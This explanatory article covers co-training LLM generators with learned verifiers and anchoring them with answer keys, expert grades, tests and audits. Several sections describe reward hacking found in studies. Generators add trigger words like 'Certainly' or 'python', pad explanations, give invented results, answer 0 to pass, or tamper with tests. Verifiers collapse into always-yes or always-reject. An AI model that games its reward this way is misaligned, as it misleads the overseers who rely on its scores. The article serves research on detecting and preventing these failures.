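# Keeping a co-trained verifier accurate with external ground truth

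## What is a co-trained verifier, and what does it mean to anchor one?

Developers improve large language models at mathematics, programming and similar work partly by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model that writes the attempts is the *generator*, also called the policy, and the score is the *reward*. A *verifier* is a learned model that supplies the reward by judging whether each solution is correct. Its output may be a number, a yes-or-no verdict, or a written critique that lists faults and ends in a grade. *Co-training* means updating the generator and verifier in the same process, at once or in turns. They may be separate networks, or one network given different instructions for each job.

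The generator learns to produce outputs the verifier accepts, and the verifier learns largely from those outputs, so the two can converge on a shared error that no metric inside the training loop reveals. An *anchor* is a source of correctness labels that neither model can change by learning, such as an answer key, a program that runs tests, or a mathematician who grades proofs. Anyone who co-trains a verifier has to decide how many of these external labels to collect and where in the process to use them.

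### Learning from a comparison of answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs with high reward become more probable and outputs with low reward less so. The model needs no correct solution to copy, only a score for each thing it tries. The usual method in work on co-trained verifiers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same problem. The generator samples *N* solutions, solution *i* receives reward *Rᵢ*, and its *advantage* is

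*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

The problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" has the answer 24, because 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5 and (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24. A common mistake is to multiply the exponents themselves and answer 6. Suppose two of eight sampled solutions reach 24 and earn reward 1, while the other six answer 6 and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal. The formula depends only on the rewards, so a verifier that gave 1 to the solutions answering 6 and 0 to those answering 24 would push the generator towards 6 in the same way.

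### Why train a verifier at all

An answer key could supply the reward by itself, but many tasks have no key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding the final answer fails for this task because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof has no final answer to check. Everyday instructions raise a similar difficulty. A user may want a reply that has three bullets, names Paris and avoids the word "travel", and the model may meet only two of these requirements. For such requests, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, had a verifier judge each requirement separately and used the fraction satisfied as the reward.

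That explains why a developer would use a learned verifier, but they could still train it once and freeze it. The problem is that the generator keeps changing during training, and a frozen verifier can become less accurate as it does. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied an image generator that scores its own pictures, and froze the scoring part. As the generator changed during training, the rank correlation between the frozen judge and a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18. In mathematics, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, compared a frozen verifier with one that they updated alongside the generator. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 0.35, and the generator solved 9.8% of AIME 2025 problems at the first attempt, against 18.2% with joint updates. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems,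 so the gap amounts to two or three of them, though freezing also hurt performance on the other four benchmarks they tried. *RL Tango* (2025) tested a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, and found that a generator paired with a fixed, inaccurate verifier ended up worse than one trained with no verifier.

The source of the solutions a verifier trains on also matters. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model trained to verify its own current solutions outperformed one trained to verify solutions collected from the base model before training began.

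A frozen verifier can still improve a generator, however. Dash and colleagues used a much larger outside model, GPT-OSS-120B, as a fixed verifier for a 7-billion-parameter generator. After 200 training steps, the generator's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade, had risen from 73.9% to 84.0%. When the fixed verifier was the generator's own initial version, the score barely changed, at 73.8%. The case for co-training is therefore strongest when no better verifier is available, as when training a frontier model.

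### One round, step by step

*RL Tango* is a good example because its generator and verifier are separate models and it uses external ground truth in a simple way. Each training round works as follows.

1. The system draws a problem from a stock of about 455,000 mathematics questions with known answers. A *known-answer problem* is one whose answer somebody established independently of the models in training.
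2. The generator samples five solutions, each divided into numbered steps.
3. The verifier receives the question and one solution, without the answer. It writes a judgment of every step and a final verdict, correct or incorrect.
4. The system computes the generator's reward. One part is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise; the other comes from the verifier's step judgments. The verifier's share starts at a weight of 0.1 under GRPO and decays to 0.001, which limits the damage that a bad judgment can do late in training. **Outside truth enters here, through the generator's reward.**
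5. GRPO updates the generator. Steps 1 to 5 happen three times for every verifier update.
6. The verifier earns 1 if its final verdict agrees with the answer key about the solution, and 0 if not, plus a smaller reward for proper format. **Outside truth enters here, through the verifier's labels.**
7. GRPO updates the verifier, and the next round begins with both models changed.

External ground truth can enter in two other places. The first is **the critique's score**. The label in step 6 covers only the final verdict, so a verifier can earn full reward for calling a wrong solution wrong while pointing to a fault that does not exist. To address this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the critiques, which was the starting point of what they call meta-verification. The second is **the audit**, which takes place outside the loop. This test, known as a *gold audit*, checks the verifier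 against trusted labels that are never used to train either model. The *RL Tango* verifier was tested this way on ProcessBench, a set of competition problems with annotated reasoning errors. It scored 43.9 out of 100, which was the best result for its size but still far from reliable.

A training round can also run without any external ground truth. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 solutions to each problem and took the most frequent answer as the correct one. The verifier then judged a sample of the solutions that reached this answer, and the system discarded the problem unless most verdicts were favourable. They trained the verifier to label the most frequent answer "correct" and the rarest "incorrect". On the smallest of their three models, verification accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. A loop without anchors can therefore improve, but Pan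 and colleagues could establish the improvement only because MATH500 comes with an answer key.

### Names for the errors

Suppose the verifier judges ten solutions to the divisor problem, of which six correctly answer 24 and four incorrectly answer 6. The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. If it accepts one of the four wrong solutions, the rate is 25%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. If it rejects three of the six correct solutions, the rate is 50%.

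Neither rate means much alone. A verifier that rejects everything, for example, has a false-accept rate of zero. The verifier in *RL Tango* collapsed into this behavior early in training, when almost all solutions were wrong and always answering "incorrect" earned nearly the full reward. *RL Tango* fixed this by giving more weight to the rare correct solutions.

The more familiar term "false positive" is confusing here because Shao and colleagues use it for accepting a wrong proof, while Pan and colleagues use it for rejecting a correct solution. The filter in *CoVerRL* began with a false-accept rate of about 78% and ended slightly above 50%, while its false-reject rate stayed at about 5%. It was still accepting about half of the wrong solutions, which is easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. Li and colleagues penalise false accepts more heavily than false rejects, reasoning that a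 verifier's main use is to stop errors that look convincing.

*Calibration* is agreement between the verifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. About nine in ten of the solutions it marks as 90% likely to be correct should be correct. This differs from *ranking*, which means placing good solutions above bad ones. A verifier that gives a 24 a score of 0.95 and a 6 a score of 0.90 ranks the pair correctly but is badly calibrated on the second. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, inflation that raises every score on a problem equally cancels out. Inflation does harm when a score is compared with a fixed threshold, for instance when the system decides whether to accept a solution or discard a problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) distinguishes the two properties by running deliberately damaged verifiers alongside an exact one. A verifier with one rule missing showed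 a reward gap of 0.057 and preferred the worse of two texts 4.2% of the time. Another, which looked only at outcomes, chose between texts no better than chance.

A *pseudo-label* is a label that the models produce themselves and that training treats as true. If five of eight solutions answer 6 and the other three answer 24, a majority vote labels 6 as correct and 24 as wrong.

*Joint drift* is a growing gap between what the generator and verifier agree is correct and what is actually correct. In the divisor problem, the generator might at first give the wrong answer 6 occasionally, and the verifier might pass half of those solutions. Later, the generator answers 6 nearly every time and the verifier passes every one, so the average reward rises. Dash and colleagues observed this kind of drift when one network served as both generator and verifier without safeguards. Over 400 steps, its IFEval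 score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% while its measured reward rose. Causes of drift include reward hacking, in which the generator finds outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, and the consensus trap, in which repeated voting reinforces a common mistake.

### An anchor can correct, or it can reveal

Developers can use an anchor to update the verifier's parameters or only to check whether the verifier can still be trusted. For the first purpose, Dash and colleagues mixed "gold" examples, each a response and a requirement with a known label, into the training of their shared model. They also added pseudo-labelled outputs from the current generator, because a verifier that is well calibrated on a fixed set may be badly calibrated on the generator's current outputs. This addition raised the IFEval score only slightly, from 75.6% to 76.3%.

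A developer cannot safely use the same labels to train a verifier and to audit it. Training pulls the verifier's verdicts towards the labels it sees, so its agreement with those labels stops being evidence of its accuracy on other solutions. A verifier might reach 99% accuracy on 500 labelled solutions, partly by memorising them, but only 70% on new ones. A team that repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the best audit score is also training on the audit labels, though slowly and indirectly.

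New problems do not make a test independent if the scoring method is the same as in training. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training with Dafny, a programming language whose checker tries to prove that code meets its formal specification. Average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but the paper takes this as evidence that the model had learned to satisfy the checking pipeline, not necessarily that it had improved at the original tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing a trained generator by some means other than the model that rewarded it.

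Shao and colleagues used both their own verifier and mathematical experts to grade proofs. Their final verifier graded the proofs for 91 in-house problems, which is weak evidence because the generator was trained to satisfy that line of verifiers. Experts graded the competition proofs, so those results, including 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam exam, are much stronger evidence. Chen and Pan used their anchor, a panel of outside scorers, only for measurement while they diagnosed the failure. Once they began using the panel's scores as rewards, for one in sixteen of the generated images, they based the final comparison on two separate benchmarks.

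An anchor can make mistakes. An answer key passes a solution that reached 24 by luck, and Chen and Pan's outside scorers are learned models. Both qualify as anchors because co-training cannot change them, although a generator can still find their blind spots.

Programs offer other kinds of anchor. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained one model to write both code and tests for it. Trusted tests graded the code, and each test the model wrote earned reward only if better programs tended to pass it and worse ones tended to fail it. *VeriCUA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer. Its judge starts from example verifications whose verdicts match outcomes that a program can check, and then earns reward for correct verdicts.

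| Anchor | What it labels | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | A solution's final answer, and through it the verifier's verdict | Somebody must already have solved the problem; faulty reasoning goes unnoticed |
| Expert grades for solutions | A whole proof or argument | Specialist time, which grows as errors become subtler |
| Expert grades for critiques | Whether the named faults exist and justify the score | Specialist time, though checking a named fault is easier than finding one |
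| Proof assistants and program verifiers | A formal proof or program, against its formal statement | Translation into a formal language, and care that the statement means what was intended |
| Unit tests and execution | What a program does, or the end state of a computer task | Writing the tests and running every candidate; untested cases get no label |
| Outside scorers | A sample of the generator's outputs | Computation for each output scored; the scorers' own errors |
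| Held-out audits and human spot-checks | The verifier's verdicts on recent outputs | Trusted labels that nobody may spend on training |

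## How do a generator and a verifier go wrong together?

A generator and a verifier can drift together through the consensus trap, through reward hacking, or because the verifier stops distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. These failures can reinforce one another, since a reward hack that spreads through the generator's outputs eventually looks like consensus.

### Rewarding the most common answer

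The simplest way to train without labels uses no learned verifier. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model samples many answers to a problem, takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label, and earns reward for each solution that reaches it. This is sensible because a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that such training will keep helping as long as the vote remains more accurate.

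Rewarding agreement makes the outputs more alike, and a vote among nearly identical outputs adds little to a single answer. If the majority is wrong, training also makes the mistake more common. Pan and colleagues measured this problem, called the consensus trap, by running TTRL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, using competition problems from the MATH training set without their answers. *Label accuracy*, the share of problems whose majority answer was correct, stayed near 70%. *Reward accuracy*, the share of individual rewards that matched what an answer key would have given, fell from about 95% to about 80%.

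The divisor problem shows how reward accuracy can fall while label accuracy stays the same. Suppose three of eight solutions answer 6 and the others answer 4, 12, 16, 18 and 24. The pseudo-label is 6, so the three 6s wrongly earn 1 and the correct answer, 24, wrongly earns 0. The other four solutions are wrong and correctly earn 0, so half the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. If training then moves all eight solutions to 6, the label is still wrong, but now every reward is wrong too. When the label is correct, all the rewards are correct, so reward accuracy can never fall below label accuracy. In the TTRL run, reward accuracy fell three-fifths of the way to label accuracy.

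TTRL still raised the model's first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 53.5% to 65.1%, so in this run the trap limited the gains without reversing them. But *Co-rewarding* (2025) found sharp declines under majority-vote training on three Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy verifiers, cites a case in which accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions learned to answer 0 to different problems. On a question about dissolving sucrose, it reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

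Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, worked out the push that majority voting exerts. For a problem with two possible answers and three samples per update, let *p* be the probability of one answer. The average push on that answer's log-odds is proportional to

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. A correct answer's probability therefore tends to rise if it starts at 60% and fall toward 0 if it starts at 40%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result for any number of answers, in which the most likely answer's probability goes to 1, whether or not it is correct.

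That explains why each problem settles on its own initial favourite, but not why a model would give the same answer to all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) had found a clue, which Ding set out to explain. Training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Ding's explanation is that problems share parameters, and some parameters move every answer in the same direction, such as a general preference for one value. With *N* problems, the parameters specific to each problem receive 1/*N* of the training signal, while a shared parameter receives signal from all of them. A larger set leaves each problem undecided for longer, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

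*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)]),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, *a* is the model's initial confidence in log-odds, and *F*\* is the largest value *F* can take. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial confidence of about 62%, the switch came near 536 problems. Below that size, each problem kept its own answer. Well above it, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance. Models that began more than about 79% confident never collapsed in these simulations.

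Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compare sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse in every run, and putting it back caused collapse, which supports the mechanism. The threshold is not yet useful for planning, however. Predictions made from the network before training were correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

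A learned verifier can create the same kind of loop if it is trained on its own labels. Chen and Pan trained their image generator in five rounds of 2,000 steps. After each round, they updated the scorer on new images it had labelled itself. Each update briefly improved the scorer's agreement with the outside panel, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.19 in the last.

### How a trick spreads

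A generator can also exploit a mistake that only the verifier makes. Suppose 2% of outputs use a trick that always passes, perhaps a closing phrase that the verifier has learned to associate with correct proofs. Honest outputs pass 60% of the time. Suppose also that each type's share grows in proportion to its reward:

new share = old share × pass rate of that type / average pass rate.

The average pass rate starts at 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608, so the trick's share after one round is 0.02/0.608, or 3.3%. Each round multiplies the ratio of trick outputs to honest ones by 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so trick outputs outnumber honest ones after eight rounds. The table assumes that honest outputs pass exactly when they are correct and that trick outputs are always wrong.

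| Round | Outputs using the trick | Average score | Outputs that are correct | False-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 61% | 59% | 5% |
| 4 | 14% | 65% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 | 55% | 82% | 27% | 75% |
| 12 | 90% | 96% | 6% | 96% |

The verifier follows the same rule in every row. Its false-accept rate rises because a growing share of the generator's wrong outputs are the one kind the verifier accepts. A low rate before training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

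The update rule is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that GRPO follows a related equation, but in their version a rare type grows more slowly at first, so the eight rounds are not a forecast. The example also holds the honest pass rate at 60%. Training would normally raise it, and at 100% the trick would have no advantage. Tricks have the largest advantage on hard problems, where honest attempts often fail.

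Updating the verifier would help if its new labels marked the generator's trick as wrong. Labels from a majority vote may instead mark it as correct, because if the outputs that use the trick share an answer, that answer is the majority by round eight. In programming, the trick may be to tamper with the tests.

### When the verifier stops judging

A verifier can also settle into a fixed response that earns reward without examining the solution. Pan and colleagues encountered this when they combined majority-vote labels with PAG, a method in which one model solves a problem, checks its solution, and revises it after a negative verdict. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the verifier ended up rejecting almost every solution, whether correct or wrong. Since each rejection triggered a revision, the model discarded correct answers, and its accuracy after revision dropped from around 45% to almost zero.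 Its first-attempt accuracy then collapsed too.

Pan and colleagues blame the collapse on the training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while the rest are wrong in many different ways, so the verifier learned much more about rejecting solutions than about accepting them. Their own system used equal numbers of both kinds of example and avoided the collapse, but it also replaced PAG's training algorithm with GRPO, so the comparison does not show that balance alone prevented it.

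Dash and colleagues observed the opposite failure, which they call "always-yes collapse", in the run described earlier where one network both generated and verified responses without safeguards. They give two reasons. First, a network is most likely to overrate the responses it finds easiest to produce. Second, when the generator and verifier share parameters, the measured reward can rise because the responses improve or because the verifier becomes more lenient, and ordinary training does not favour better responses over leniency. If the verifier is a separate network, the generator's update cannot make it more lenient.

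These failures can occur even when the labels are accurate. In *$V_1$*, trusted program tests supplied the verifier's labels, yet the verifier could still learn to score every solution 0.5, which was safe because it was never off by more than 0.5. The remedy was to reward only scores within 0.2 of the correct label, which is either 0 or 1. When the verifier trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator could also drift towards empty programs, which were easy to reject and earned the verifier high reward.

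### Why agreement cannot expose a shared error

Suppose every solution to the divisor problem gives the wrong answer, 6, and the verifier accepts them all. Agreement is 100%, as it would be if 6 were correct. Any other measure computed only from the answers and verdicts would also be the same in both cases. Only a measure that depends on the true answer can distinguish them.

Agreement between judges is good evidence when their errors are independent. Two judges who each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), and 94% of those shared answers are correct. If they make identical errors, they agree on every question, but only 80% of the shared answers are correct. Models that learn from each other's outputs move towards making the same errors, so they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are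 right.

Pan and colleagues tested a filter that relied on agreement alone, discarding problems on which the most frequent answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes. Label accuracy improved at first, but the benefit faded as the outputs converged, because wrong answers came to have large majorities too. *Checking the Checkers* similarly concludes that methods that stabilise training without an outside signal delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

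### Random and systematic errors

The harm from a verifier's errors depends on whether the generator can learn to cause or avoid them. *Random* errors occur at one fixed rate for correct answers and another for wrong answers, regardless of what the answers contain. *Systematic* errors depend on what the generator wrote.

For random errors, the theory is reassuring. Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier by Youden's index,

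*J* = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate.

A verifier with a false-accept rate of 25% and a false-reject rate of 50% has *J* = 0.25. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct solutions over wrong ones equals *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong solutions die out when *J* is positive, though more slowly when it is small, and take over when *J* is negative. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards and found the predicted switch at *J* = 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats errors as random, and derives corrections that make the training signal right on average once the developer has estimated the error rates.

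The trick in the table breaks the assumption behind these results. *J* stays positive in every round, falling from 0.95 to 0.04, while accuracy drops from 59% to 6%. All the false accepts are for one kind of output, which the generator can always produce.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this improvement but hardly changed where it ended. The planted false accepts had more serious effects:

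- When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the truth, its false-accept rate approached 100% by about step 50. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, and accuracy levelled off below its potential.
- When it accepted any output containing "Certainly", the models put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy again levelled off.
- When it accepted any output containing "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero. The models wrote code-like text and followed it with an invented result. For the sum above, one output gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

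The two words differ in the behaviour that accompanies them. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantage that a perfect verifier would assign to each output that contains a given trigger. Common triggers with a positive average tended to produce a plateau, and common ones with a negative average produced collapse. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded away.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues narrowed the "close enough" range to one side of the true answer, so the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Training went worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. The experiments cover a single arithmetic task with errors chosen by hand, so they show what can happen but not how often real verifiers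 fail in each way.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Training moves the generator towards outputs that the verifier scores too high and away from outputs it scores too low. Wrongful acceptance therefore tends to become more frequent during training, while wrongful rejection often becomes less frequent. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but this only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. If a verifier rejects everything on some topic, however, the generator has no such workaround and learns nothing on that topic.

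*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares the two kinds of error by training a language model to explain a program's decisions. The program allows or blocks an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model explains each decision by naming the features behind it, and the true score measures how well it picked them. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a computer can calculate this score exactly by listing every smallest set of features that settles each decision. The paper trains a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of several flawed verifiers and records the true score during training. A verifier is *optimistic* if it overrates explanations on average and *pessimistic* if it underrates them.

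The true score began at 0.731. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One optimistic verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. By the end of training, it gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were enough. Training with a pessimistic verifier that misread each feature 30% of the time similarly lowered the true score, to 0.641. But the training score was only 0.456, so a developer watching it would have seen that something was wrong.

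The two verifiers were not equally inaccurate, so the study also fitted a formula for damage, meaning the true score lost relative to training on the exact score:

damage ≈ β · *s* · *u*.

*s* is how often the verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and *u* is the share of training steps in which the rewards differ enough to provide a training signal. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.6, the loss is about 0.22 for optimistic verifiers and 0.09 for pessimistic ones. Verifiers that scored explanations too high or too low but mostly ranked them correctly did little harm. Training with one that lacked a rule ended at 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs, about the same as exact training.

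The direction of this result is better supported than its size. In a second implementation, the ratio between the two kinds of damage was 3.2 instead of 2.3, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The padding verifier did some damage in all ten replication runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. All the models were small and the task was unusual. The study also cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics, in which random false rejects did more damage than random false accepts. This is compatible with the study's own result, since a generator cannot learn to exploit errors that occur at random.

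### A loop that improved without outside labels

A generator and verifier trained together without external ground truth need not drift. Pan and colleagues trained their system, CoVerRL, on the MATH problems without using the answers, and label accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from about 75% to 88%. Reward accuracy stayed above 90%, whereas TTRL's had fallen to about 80%.

Two features seem to matter most. First, the verifier reasons about each solution before giving a verdict, which can expose a mistake that a vote count would miss. When Pan and colleagues removed the reasoning, the verdicts shrank from over 500 tokens to a stock sentence within 100 steps, and accuracy fell. Second, the system trains the verifier on equal numbers of judgments of the most frequent answer and the rarest. GRPO then gives more weight to whichever the verifier is less sure about. If it accepts the frequent answer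 95% of the time and the rare one 50% of the time, the weights are proportional to √(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.22 and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so most of the training teaches the verifier to reject.

The labels are often wrong, but a frequent answer is more likely to be correct than a rare one. The verifier can therefore learn something about what errors look like and apply it to problems where the majority is mistaken. Updating the verifier was important, as it had been for Li and colleagues. Freezing it lowered first-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 69.0% to 64.6%, slightly below TTRL's 65.1%.

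Pan and colleagues tested three models: Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, their accuracy after self-correction was 5.7, 5.9 and 4.7 percentage points higher, respectively, than with TTRL. The verifiers also improved on solutions from outside their training. On the mathematics part of RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the Llama verifier's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0.

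Some of the rise in label accuracy probably comes from discarding problems, because the reported figure appears to cover only the problems CoVerRL's filter keeps. Suppose the majority answer is right on 70% of all problems, as under TTRL. About 74% of the retained labels would be correct at the filter's initial error rates, close to the reported starting point, and about 81% at its final error rates. To reach 88% at those final rates, the majority answer would have to be right on roughly 80% of all problems. By this rough estimate, about half the gain comes from a better filter and half from a better generator.

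CoVerRL's lead over TTRL also depends on its looser limit on how far one update can raise an output's probability, which helps keep answers varied. With the standard limit, its average lead on the smallest model shrank from 5.7 points to about 1.7. TTRL collapsed when Pan and colleagues gave it the looser limit, so the verifier may be what makes that limit safe.

These runs lasted two passes through a set of short-answer problems on which the majority answer was usually right. On a problem where the most common answer is a shared misconception and the rarest is correct, CoVerRL's labels would train the verifier to accept the misconception and reject the correct answer.

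## How are problems with known answers mixed into verifier training?

An answer key gives the right label even when most of the generator's solutions share a mistake, so developers can use problems with known answers to correct the verifier on the mistakes the generator is making now. In the basic method, they collect the generator's latest solutions to these problems, label each one by checking its final answer against the key, and reward the verifier for giving the same label.

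### The training loop

When only some of the problems have known answers, one round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of problems from both groups.
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from the current generator.
3. For a known-answer problem, extract each solution's final answer and compare it with the key. A match gives the label 1, and anything else gives 0.
4. For any other problem, produce a pseudo-label, for instance by majority vote, and drop the cases where it looks unreliable.
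5. Have the verifier judge each solution without seeing the key, and reward every verdict that matches the label.
6. Update the verifier and the generator, then start again with solutions from the new generator.

Step 3 can introduce errors because a program has to find the answer in the text and recognise that, say, 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore treats correctness as relative to a particular version of the checking program, and recommends that papers report the version and its known failures. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of one common checker, Math-Verify, on 1,098 labelled solutions. Math-Verify accepted 15 of the 549 wrong solutions but rejected 204 of the 549 correct ones. A verifier trained on Math-Verify's verdicts would learn to reject correct answers in unusual formats.

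The verifier's side of the loop amounts to maximising

*J*(φ) = λ · Eₐ[1(*v* = *c*)] + (1 − λ) · Eᵤ[*w* · 1(*v* = *ĉ*)].

Here φ denotes the verifier's parameters and *v* its verdict, and 1(…) equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The average Eₐ is taken over current solutions to known-answer problems, where *c* is the label from the answer key. The average Eᵤ is taken over current solutions to the other problems, where *ĉ* is the pseudo-label and *w*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the developer trusts that label. The weight λ sets how much the known answers count.

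Suppose a mistake is equally common in known-answer and pseudo-labelled problems. The answer key always marks it wrong, while the pseudo-labels mark it correct 75% of the time. With *w* = 1, rejecting the mistake earns λ + 0.25(1 − λ) and accepting it earns 0.75(1 − λ), so training favours rejection once λ exceeds one third. This assumes the verifier treats both groups alike. If it can tell them apart, perhaps because every known-answer problem is short and easy, it can learn to reject the mistake in known-answer problems and accept it in pseudo-labelled ones.

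Dash and colleagues trained their model on a mixture of gold and pseudo-labelled examples. The model judged each response several times, and the system reused only judgments that were consistent enough. Gold labels alone did not remove the shared model's incentive to become lenient, so the researchers added a penalty for approving requirements that a response fails.

The first term does not need a single correct answer. *URPO* (2025) trains one model on checkable problems, open-ended requests and sets of responses ranked by experts. When the model acts as judge, its reward is the rank correlation between its ordering of the responses and the experts'.

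The four systems below use known-answer problems only, which corresponds to λ = 1.

### Step-by-step judgments, one label

The verdict-only reward in *RL Tango* also affects the verifier's comments on individual steps. For each verifier update, the system takes one solution per problem and samples five judgments of it. If three judgments rightly reject the solution and two wrongly accept it, GRPO gives each correct judgment an advantage of +0.82 and each incorrect one −1.22, leaving aside the small reward for format. The advantage applies to the whole text of a judgment, so step comments that tend to accompany correct verdicts also become more likely.

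In the generator's reward, each of a solution's *K* steps earns +1/*K* if the verifier approves it and −1/*K* if not, which removes any incentive to add steps. The step and answer signals combine as

*A* = (1 − α) · *A*(answer) + α · *A*(steps),

where α is the small, decaying weight on the verifier's share. The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics, so the generator is not simply copying a stronger teacher. The verifier trains alone for 40 steps first, until its judgments are accurate enough to be useful.

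After 200 updates, the generator averaged 46.1% on five competition mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. Gains were about the same size with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. On four tests outside mathematics, the average rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. The generator also matched the baseline's final accuracy on MATH500 after 60 updates instead of 200, not counting the computation used by the verifier. Because the generator received both the answer key and the verifier's feedback throughout, these comparisons measure the value of adding a co-trained verifier to an answer key, but not whether the verifier could replace the key.

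The ablations use the toy last-letter task, where a program can label every step. When both models learned, the verifier's step judgments improved along with its verdicts, although only the verdicts earned reward. When the generator was frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. The task favours this kind of learning because one wrong letter nearly always makes the final string wrong, so the label on the answer carries a lot of information about the steps. In mathematics, the answer's label is less informative about the steps. The verifier scored 53.1 out of 100 on the school-level part of ProcessBench and 36.3 on the hardest part. *STRIDE* (2026) argues that in this kind of design, step rewards from a verdict-trained verifier align poorly with the true outcome, which makes the generator's updates unreliable.

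### One model in two roles

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key to reward a single model as both solver and verifier in the solve-check-revise method described earlier. Each attempt earns 1 if it is correct, and each judgment earns 1 if it is right about the attempt.

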